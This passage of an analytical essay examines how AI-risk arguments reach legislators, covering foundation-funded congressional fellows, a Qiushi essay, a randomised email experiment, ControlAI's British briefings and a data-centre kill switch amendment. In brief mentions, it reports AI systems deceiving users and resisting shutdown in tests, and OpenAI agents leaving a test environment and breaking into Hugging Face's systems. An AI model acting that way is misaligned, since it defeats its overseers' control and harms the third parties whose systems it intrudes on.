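Open Philanthropy had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, and more than $15 million to RAND, a think tank whose staff testified to Congress about AI risk. A senator might encounter similar warnings in a public statement, from a witness and from a fellow in her own office, and count them as three independent opinions, although the same foundation had helped fund all three sources. The shared funding doesn't show that the foundation told anyone what to say, because a donor worried about extinction will naturally look for people who already share that worry.

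Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy staff member sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. She also feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought this distraction would be especially harmful because Congress might focus on AI only once.

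Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the companies that build them and so help their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. His claim about screening is slightly weakened by an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

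Zwetsloot's broader defence was that government offices lacked technical staff and needed them partly to stand up to company lobbyists. Critics also attributed the network's growth to this shortage. Travis Moore had run into the shortage as a congressional aide, when he found himself "increasingly underwater" with technology questions. He later founded TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices for a year, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

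The shortage makes the critics' worry more serious, because an office with no other technical staff can't easily check what its one technical adviser says. Fellows learn how policymaking works as well as how to explain technology. In *Doing Big Things in Policy*, an interview with Schneider, Zwetsloot and Kumar Garg, of Renaissance Philanthropy, discussed why policymaking rewards immersion and coalition-building more than technical brilliance. A fellow who learns this becomes more useful to the office and better at getting their own ideas adopted.

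Access does not prove influence. Blumenthal's and Heinrich's offices both said that their senator made his own decisions. Comparing offices with and without fellows would be misleading, because an office that takes an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI. The clearest sign of an effect on a legislator's feelings in 2023 came from testimony. After hearing Jeff Alstott of RAND and others, Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", though "underscored" suggests that he was already frightened.

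Alstott said he had also sent a detailed licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff. He asked some other recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND said this was because it wasn't final. Cases like this strengthen the argument for disclosure, whatever one thinks of licensing. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from.

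Five AI companies have funded fellows more directly, supplying about 35 percent of the money for an AI fellowship in Congress run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where the fellows worked.

By 2025 some of the criticism was coming from the right and concerned China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members worry about AI.) Two of Horizon's profiles described fellows who had worked on export controls, one of them at the agency that enforces those controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican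 who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced AI chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

The fellow may have helped, but national security hawks support export controls for their own reasons, and Banks could have introduced the bill anyway. Limits on chip sales to China reduce Nvidia's sales, so they fit poorly with the earlier charge that the fellows serve the AI industry, though they could still suit an AI company that fears Chinese competitors. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows span the ideological spectrum, and that the host organisation directs each fellow's work.

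Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary, but they are still recruiting. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised places for 2027 and a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni. TechCongress had placed 140 people by February 2026, and Moore said two-thirds of its graduates went on to public service or non-profits. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced fellows who will work on subjects such as how the government evaluates the most capable models. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes its fellows' summer research on AI governance.

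The complaint about priorities has also lasted. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but argues that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, have "outsized resources" and powerful supporters. In 2023 civil rights groups organised their own briefing on Capitol Hill about the harms of existing AI, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought the other side had more money and was much better coordinated.

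### Scientists and party journals in China

Reporters in Washington could look up Open Philanthropy's grants and ask a senator's office what its fellow did. It is much harder to trace how an argument about AI reaches China's leaders.

Chinese scientists have taken part in the same international efforts as their Western colleagues. Chinese professors signed the extinction statement, and two Tsinghua University researchers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. China also nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. These people can share the arguments within China, but their participation doesn't show that anyone in power there has listened.

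The Chinese Communist Party uses its journals to tell officials how to think about a subject. In November 2026 its main theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

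The Center for AI Safety needed famous signatories because it had no official standing. An essay in Qiushi gets its authority from the journal, so readers learn little about who was persuaded or by whom. Scientists may have convinced someone senior, or the editors may have wanted to support China's diplomacy on global AI governance, which is the essay's subject. Either way, a Chinese official now takes less political risk by repeating the warning.

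## An email experiment with American state legislators

It is hard to tell whether a fellow changed a senator's mind, because offices that take AI fellows were probably already interested in AI. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, avoided this problem in late 2021 by emailing more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy and randomly choosing what each email contained. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reported that stories and expert information both made offices more likely to respond, by about the same amount.

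### Six emails, assigned by lot

The Schiffs worked with a non-partisan AI think tank, and the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. Each email took one of three approaches:

- a narrative, such as the growing rivalry between the United States and China, or the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software;
- expert information, meaning neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet;
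- basic background on the think tank with a link to its website, which served as the control.

Each approach came in two frames, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about ethics and social effects, making six versions. This let the Schiffs measure the effects of approach and frame separately. All six versions came from the same think tank, so the experiment can't show whether a different messenger would have done better.

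Because the Schiffs assigned the emails at random, they had the comparison group that Gates lacked and could draw a causal conclusion. Any AI news that month could reach offices in all three groups, and a legislator already fascinated by AI was as likely to get the plain email as the story, so neither the news nor earlier interest can explain why one group clicked more than another. If a poll found that legislators who read expert reports care more about AI, it couldn't show whether the reading or the interest came first.

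One group could still have more of the keen offices by chance, but with about 2,400 offices in each, any imbalance is likely to be small, and statisticians can calculate how small. The Schiffs also preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance, which left them less room to search the data for a striking result. They counted what offices did, whereas Gates had to rely on what people told her.

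### How many more offices responded

The Schiffs measured whether someone clicked a link in the email, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and narratives raised it by 34 percent. (In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff put the figure for narratives at 30 percent.)

Both increases are relative to the control group, so their practical value depends on how many offices responded to the plain email. The rates in this table are illustrations:

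| If this share of the control group engaged | Extra offices per 1,000 from expert information | Extra offices per 1,000 from narratives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 14 | 17 |
| 10% | 28 | 34 |

If 5 percent of offices engaged with the plain email, sending stories to a third of the country's state legislators would get about 41 more offices to engage than the plain email would. That is a decent return for an email that costs almost nothing to send, but "34 percent more engagement" could easily lead a campaigner to expect a larger effect.

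The gap between the two treatments is too small to distinguish from chance. If the three groups were the same size and the control group's response rate was 5 percent, 6.4 percent of offices would have responded to expert information and 6.7 percent to narratives. The standard error of that 0.3-point gap would be about 0.7 points. Even at a control rate of 40 percent, the same proportional gap would not be statistically significant.

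Schiff and Schiff concluded that narratives were "just as effective" as expert information, but a result like this supports a slightly weaker claim, that expert information had no large advantage. In the 5 percent example, the data would be compatible with narratives doing anywhere from about 17 percent worse to 26 percent better. The weaker claim is still surprising for such a technical subject, on which governments have worked hard to acquire more expertise.

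The frames made no difference either. Legislators responded to ethics as readily as to competition, and this was true in both parties.

Offices in legislatures with more staff, longer sessions and higher pay responded more, and so did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. The Schiffs could not randomly assign these characteristics, so these are only correlations. But they pose a problem for anyone who wants to inform legislators by email, because the legislatures with the fewest sources of information are also the hardest to reach.

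### The limits of counting clicks

A click shows attention, the first of the four steps from attention to action. The person who clicked may have closed the page at once, or read it and disagreed. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but it shows only that someone wanted to hear more.

Some of the clicks may have come from aides rather than legislators. Aides read much of an office's email, and the higher response from well-staffed legislatures fits with this. An aide's click is poor evidence of the legislator's own interest, though a campaigner might be happy to reach an aide.

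The links also differed. The narrative and expert emails linked to a story or a fact sheet, while the control email linked to an organisation's website, which is less tempting to open. This may explain part of the increase, but it matters less for the comparison between narratives and expert information.

Results on other topics are mixed. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes Penn State research in which personal stories raised policymakers' engagement with emails about substance use. But in four large email trials with a climate change fact sheet, American policymakers clicked most often on a plain message, and less often on messages with social norms, numbers or emotional language. The Schiffs' result may not hold for another topic, or even for another story about AI.

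The emails were not mainly about catastrophic risk, which seriously limits the experiment's usefulness to anyone concerned with that risk. Legislators already have ways of thinking about competition with China and about wrongful arrests. A story about an AI system that resists being switched off might hold their attention better, or an aide might delete it as science fiction. A third frame about loss of control would have tested this.

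Legislators also know much more about AI now. The Schiffs sent their emails almost a year before ChatGPT's release. States considered about 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022, but the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* cites a count of 1,136 in 2025 alone, 136 of which became law. By October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit, had brought more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states into a working group on AI. If legislators in the states with the least experience of AI policy responded most in 2021, the same emails would probably have less effect today.

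An email also has to compete with voters and party leaders. According to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, state legislators set their priorities in response to their constituents, particularly politically engaged partisans, and to national politicians. (Daniel Schiff has separately studied the public's influence on federal AI policymakers.)

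Experiments can measure changes in legislators' positions as well as clicks. The political scientist Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, chosen at random, to see how the information changed their positions. This gave him roughly 300 cases in which a legislator had been briefed on a bill and 900 in which the legislator had not. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used experiments of this kind to study the effects of staff briefings, cues from other people and group discussion. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presented his work as part of an optimistic account of lawmakers. The same design would work for briefings on AI bills.

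### How AI becomes a party issue

Democrats and Republicans clicked on the same emails, but they did not want the same laws. In December 2021 the Schiffs invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey as a follow-up to the experiment, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, reported answers that included these:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
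|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Overall, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly on this. They disagreed about how strict the rules should be and whether police and soldiers should use AI.

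Fewer than 2 percent of offices replied, so the survey is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Legislators with no interest in AI had little reason to answer, and Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but only 54 percent of all state legislators. The small sample also makes agreement between the parties look more certain than it is. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap between the parties on a question like the one about regulating now would have to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant. The differences over police and weapons are large enough to be significant even in a sample this small.

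Jacobson and colleagues also followed five bills that became law. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased. Opponents disputed this, and a representative of defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The Republican sponsor then emphasised instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept the requirement to open them to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

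The trade association for companies that insure bail helped the sponsor, and its director was central to drafting the bill. These companies lose business when courts release people without bail, which the algorithms make easier. Their support for regulation was useful in a Republican legislature, although it had little to do with general concern about AI.

In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some of these employers to report the race of applicants and hires. Colorado's 2021 law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. A year later, the state restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools, with votes from some of the Republicans who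 had spoken against the insurance bill.

Jacobson and colleagues call one of the tactics "subsystem shopping", which means attaching a new issue to whichever established policy area has the most favorable politics. For example, both parties find it easier to discuss facial recognition in schools than in policing alone.

Legislators from both parties had shown equal interest in the ethics emails, but in these legislatures the ethical concerns both would vote to address were mostly transparency and privacy. Arguments about race tended to split the parties, and clicks on the emails would not have predicted this difference.

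The cases can't show that framing caused the splits, because too much else varied. In Colorado, ten insurance associations and no academics testified on the first bill, while six academics supported the second and only two witnesses opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues also left out bills that failed, so they could not observe any cases where framing had caused a bill to fail.

Voting records suggest that the division has grown. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined 32 final votes on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Early AI votes divided the parties less than votes on other subjects did, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall. Democrats were more likely to support bills that protected consumers, while votes on bills meant to promote the industry showed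 no clear party pattern. With so few votes, one bitterly contested bill could shift a year's average.

### The risks that state committees left out

Reports from state committees on AI are a better guide than click counts to what officials took in. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had such a committee and analysed reports from the 18 that had published one. It scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas. Benefits got more attention. For government services, the reports scored 83 percent of the possible points on benefits and 58 percent on risks, and none mentioned any risk from AI in farming.

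The researchers then compared the reports with 65 documents in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from published research:

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
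| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

Sixteen percent is three of the 18 reports. Elsewhere in the paper, Migineishvili and colleagues give 13 percent, which doesn't match any whole number of reports out of 18. None of the 18 committees mentioned the possibility that an AI system might pursue goals its designers did not intend, which was central to Gates's interviews.

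The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees. The repository collects documents written to classify AI risks, so they list many, whereas some of the committees had to advise on how their state could use AI or attract investment. One committee's report was only five pages long. A committee that left out loss of control may have thought it implausible or a matter for the federal government, or may never have discussed it.

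The people the committees heard from may partly explain this. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Parinandi gave a similar reason in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). Asked whether states treated AI as a massive risk or an ordinary issue, he said it was "a fairly normal policy problem" to them, because the most influential participants were large companies that saw it as a chance to make money.

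But a committee's silence on loss of control does not reliably predict what its state will do. California's 2023 report is one of the 18, yet the state later included loss of control in Senate Bill 53.

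## Briefings of British parliamentarians by a campaign group

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has asked British parliamentarians to attend a 45-minute briefing and then sign a public statement that mentions extinction. By 5 May 2026, 125 of them had signed. The people who have written most about the campaign either work for ControlAI or support it, so their figures need careful reading.

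### Cold emails and what the briefings contained

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how the group, which started with no contacts in Parliament, got its meetings. García Martínez, who leads its work with parliamentarians, first looked for members with an interest in AI, but this was slow. Cold emails worked better than she expected, as long as she kept following up with people who didn't answer. Nobody got angry about the follow-ups, and some people thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

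She advises against opening a briefing with the claim that AI could cause extinction. The parliamentarian will ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group doesn't have the authority to answer convincingly. She first hands over the 2023 extinction statement with its list of signatories, explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of the big AI companies on the list. She then explains what worries these people.

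The explanation starts with the idea that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from data, and its developers understand little of what goes on inside it. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that when AI systems deceive their users or resist shutdown, nobody has programmed them to. García Martínez cited tests by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, as evidence.

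She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that they are safe before anyone uses them. A listener who doesn't think AI is as dangerous as these things can reject the comparison. It is also imperfect because engineers know how to test a bridge, while laboratory tests for loss of control are still an uncertain guide to what happens outside the laboratory. If nobody can yet prove that the most advanced AI is safe, a rule requiring proof would amount to a ban. That would suit ControlAI, but a parliamentarian who accepted the comparison might not have expected it.

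Some parliamentarians suspected the chief executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replied that Hinton had left Google to speak out, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Another parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. García Martínez suggests asking people who believe this whether boards always work perfectly.

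Her talking points include polls of the public but no surveys of AI researchers. A parliamentarian who heard only about the signatories would not learn how much researchers disagree about the danger.

### What parliamentarians have time to learn

García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used chatbots for little more than simple tasks such as help with a speech, and one aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". She didn't test anyone, so the estimate is her impression. It may also underrepresent people who already knew the subject, since they had less reason to accept an introductory briefing.

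The main obstacle was lack of time. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mostly on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures typically have two to four, and some peers have none. An MP's aide who covered policy full time and divided a 40-hour week equally among 20 subjects would have two hours a week for AI, which is enough to follow the news but not to work through many technical papers.

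Much of what did reach these offices came from companies. Several people, especially MPs and their aides, told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they welcomed the chance to put "silly questions" to someone else. lgonza and a co-writer, who belong to a community that works with ControlAI, checked official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and ControlAI was mainly trying to reach backbenchers, so these counts are better evidence of access than of influence.

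Akash Wasil found congressional staff in Washington similarly eager for information when he held about 50 to 70 meetings with them in May and June 2023. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue between Akash and hath, describes how he too got his meetings by emailing strangers. He wrote to aides who covered technology and mentioned that he was at the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement during those weeks. The Center approved the trip, but it was his idea. He concluded that Congress had no settled opinions on AI policy and that many people there wanted to learn, though he wasn't sure this would last if the parties took sides.

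Wasil thought it helped to expose staff to the same ideas repeatedly, because each of them had about a hundred other priorities. Someone replied that many of those priorities have their own advocates doing the same, and that offices hire many aides for their skill at pretending to listen. García Martínez had noticed the same politeness in Britain, where nobody told her that a meeting had been a waste of time. She therefore ignored compliments and looked for actions, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event.

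This makes her account better evidence of influence than Wasil's, because his meetings had no comparable test. Of ControlAI's first 140 briefings in Britain, 126 were with parliamentarians themselves, whereas Wasil met aides. ControlAI has since started work in Washington, where its staff met 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices in about nine months.

Congressional aides still had gaps in their knowledge. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who visited at least five offices in December 2024 where aides were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House did not know that people can't readily interpret what goes on inside a language model.

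Even parliamentarians who accepted the argument were reluctant to be the first to say so publicly. When ControlAI showed its statement to a number of MPs and aides, they all predicted that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because each signer was taking a risk alone. Another difficulty was that people who agreed with the briefing didn't know what to do next. One parliamentarian interrupted to say that they could go home very aware of the problem and still not know how to help. García Martínez now suggests next steps earlier in the conversation.

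### Counting the supporters

The published figures cover different periods and count different things. The February figures come from García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and the May 2026 figures come from lgonza.

| Date | Meetings so far | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | About one in three of those briefed |
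| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, plus follow-ups | Over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 |

Of the 140 first briefings, 42 percent were for MPs, 35 percent for peers and 22 percent for members of the devolved legislatures.

lgonza gives the success rate of the meetings as about 48.5 percent, counting only politicians who had not supported the campaign before they met its staff. Dividing the 125 signatories by the 160 meetings gives a higher figure, 78 percent, because it includes people who signed without being persuaded at a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with politicians who did not already support the campaign, they would have produced only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so signatories must have signed by email or before their meeting began, and the true number is probably higher because some of the 160 meetings were follow-ups.

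The rise from one in three to about one in two doesn't show that the briefings improved. Someone García Martínez briefed in April 2025 had a few weeks to sign before the first count and more than a year before the second. Later, parliamentarians could also see colleagues' names on the list, and supporters were introducing people they thought would be sympathetic. If the signing rate among the first 70 people stayed at one in three and the rate for all 140 was 48.5 percent, about 64 percent of the second 70 signed. If many of the first 70 signed late, the rate for new people may hardly have changed.

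Both rates also suffer from a selection effect, because they leave out everyone who turned down a meeting. ControlAI was already emailing strangers, so it could have dealt with this easily by choosing at random whom to email first. Six months later, it could have searched the record of debates to see whether the first group had spoken about superintelligence more often than those not yet emailed.

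García Martínez believes that support began to spread by itself once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters. The totals partly bear this out. The campaign had about 23 supporters (one in three of 70) by mid-May 2025 and, by her account, more than 100 by December, a gain of about 11 a month. But it gained at most 25 more by 5 May 2026, or about five a month. Either the spread slowed or ControlAI turned its attention from signatures to legislation.

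### Comparison with other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-writer compared the campaign with eight others and called it one of the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found in recent British political history. They are not independent judges. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclosed this and asked readers for criticism.

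The comparison is hard to make because the campaigns collected different things, from MPs' signatures to voters' pledges. ControlAI's 125 supporters include 32 members of devolved legislatures, and the remaining 93 are split almost equally between MPs and peers. Dividing the number of MPs by the length of each campaign gives a fairer picture:

| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
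| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against climate policies) | about 50 | 36 | 1.4 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 180 | 0.7 |

On this measure ControlAI is in the middle. If peers count too, it is ahead of Zero Hour, with 5.8 parliamentarians a month against 3.7. Monthly averages favour short campaigns, since long ones have usually run out of easy recruits. ControlAI's rate is calculated over 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began in September 2024, which would lower the rate to about 2.3 MPs a month.

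The claim about resources is stronger. ControlAI had about three people briefing British politicians, and when it started, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. A wealthy donor chaired the People's Pledge, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. About 200,000 people helped the Big Ask by writing to their MPs, and the campaign asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that is very easy for them to sign.

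Another of lgonza's comparisons is flawed. A campaign for Palestinian rights signed up 6.8 percent of all British councillors, and lgonza says ControlAI signed up 8.9 percent of parliamentarians. That figure treats 125 signatories as a share of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the size of the Commons and Lords without the devolved legislatures. Only 93 of the 125 are from the Commons and Lords, or about 6.6 percent of 1,400, so the two campaigns signed up about the same share.

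The Big Ask also got further than ControlAI in the same time. The government announced a climate change bill eighteen months after the Big Ask's launch, and the bill later became law. ControlAI reached the eighteen-month mark in June 2026, when the Commons debated an amendment it had helped to write.

### What a signature shows about belief

The statement that parliamentarians sign first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for action on the risk of extinction. It then says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

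Only the second part commits the signer to a belief about the danger, and it doesn't mention extinction. The first part accurately reports what other people have said, so a sceptic could honestly sign it. The third appeals to people who want regulation for any reason, including opposition members who want to hold the government to its promises. lgonza calls the whole text "a statement recognising AI extinction risk", which reads more into the signatures than the wording supports.

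The statement also leaves out the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. García Martínez says that conversations moved on to a ban as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. That is a sensible way to build a coalition, but backing the statement does not show that the 125 parliamentarians support a ban.

Some parliamentarians have gone further of their own accord. According to García Martínez, MPs called for a ban in debates and newspaper articles in December 2025. In January 2026, peers raised the threat from superintelligent AI in two House of Lords debates, one about an international moratorium, and pressed ministers on whether the government would consider a ban. Speaking in a debate takes more conviction than signing, because other members can challenge the speaker.

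ControlAI probably helped bring about the debates, though it is hard to say how much. García Martínez herself names two other causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed at which AI was entering everyday life. Pressure from voters seems to have mattered less for signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. The emails may also have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

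### The kill switch amendment

In March 2026 supporters of the campaign tried to change the law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, drafted an amendment with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru sponsored it. They attached it to a government cyber-security bill that extended existing rules to data centres, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues would call subsystem shopping.

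The amendment, new clause 12, would have allowed the government to take "last-resort" powers to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised an important network or information system;
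- an AI system in use at a data centre had caused this or contributed to it;
- the result was reasonably likely to be large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, and operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises. The government would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence.

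According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that the switch would cover both AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. The text seems narrower, because it applies to AI systems already available to many people in Britain or to essential services, and only after something has compromised a network. A company could apparently train a superintelligent system in Britain without meeting either condition, and the government's only duty would be to mention such systems in its reports.

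The Commons debated the clause on 16 June. Sobel said he would not push it to a vote (Hansard, 2026). Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, supported it and warned that superintelligent systems could act outside human control. The minister replied that the bill already let the government order regulated organisations to act when a threat to their networks endangers national security, and that such an order could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. This power covers much of what the clause proposed, but it doesn't require data centres to practise shutting down or the government to report on superintelligence.

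MPs did not vote on the clause, so nobody knows how many of those who signed ControlAI's statement would have supported it against the government's wishes. It would probably have failed. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records votes on three other amendments that day, and MPs rejected all of them by margins of 84 to 178.

The speeches are weaker evidence of belief than they look. Sobel and Ward both spoke of having "the right safeguards in place to avoid catastrophic outcomes" and used similar wording about staying ahead of threats to national infrastructure, which suggests they were working from the same briefing note. This is normal in Parliament. In the same debate Graeme Downie, a Labour MP, thanked the Campaign for Secure Technology for its work on his amendments and speech. García Martínez wants supporters to be able to explain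 the issue in their own words, and speeches based on a shared script don't show whether they can.

By 21 August, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had tabled a revised version of the clause in the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Operators who failed to comply with its requirements would face up to two years in prison. Kidron also proposed a stricter clause of her own. Providers of some AI services would have to show that their systems could not evade human oversight or copy themselves in dangerous ways, and the AI Security Institute would have to approve the systems before release. Her clause addresses the dangers that ControlAI describes more closely than the kill switch does, but her explanatory note credits an international call for "red lines" on AI and doesn't mention ControlAI.

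In September the government rejected the kill switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which repeats a BBC report, says the government thought blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it were still available elsewhere. This objection differed from the one in June. It is a good argument against relying on the switch to contain a superintelligent system, which might be running abroad, and ControlAI itself thinks only an international agreement would be enough. But it gives little reason not to shut down a British data centre that is the source of an attack.

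The government then proposed AI powers of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described what appears to be the same amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

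ControlAI's supporters had argued for seven months that the bill neglected AI, so they may have helped bring this about, but the government also had other reasons to act. In the June debate, MPs repeatedly cited Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and cyber-attacks that had already cost British hospitals and companies millions of pounds.

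## Warnings from AI company researchers and the US Congress in September 2026

In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress demanded urgent action on AI within three days of a social media thread by a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic. By comparison, ControlAI spent more than a year persuading its first 100 British parliamentarians to sign a statement about AI. Reporters followed the reaction in Congress almost day by day, so readers can check which proposals came before the thread and which came after it. The cause of the reaction is harder to identify, because several events that might have alarmed legislators happened within about eight weeks.

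### From the July disclosure to the September briefing

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

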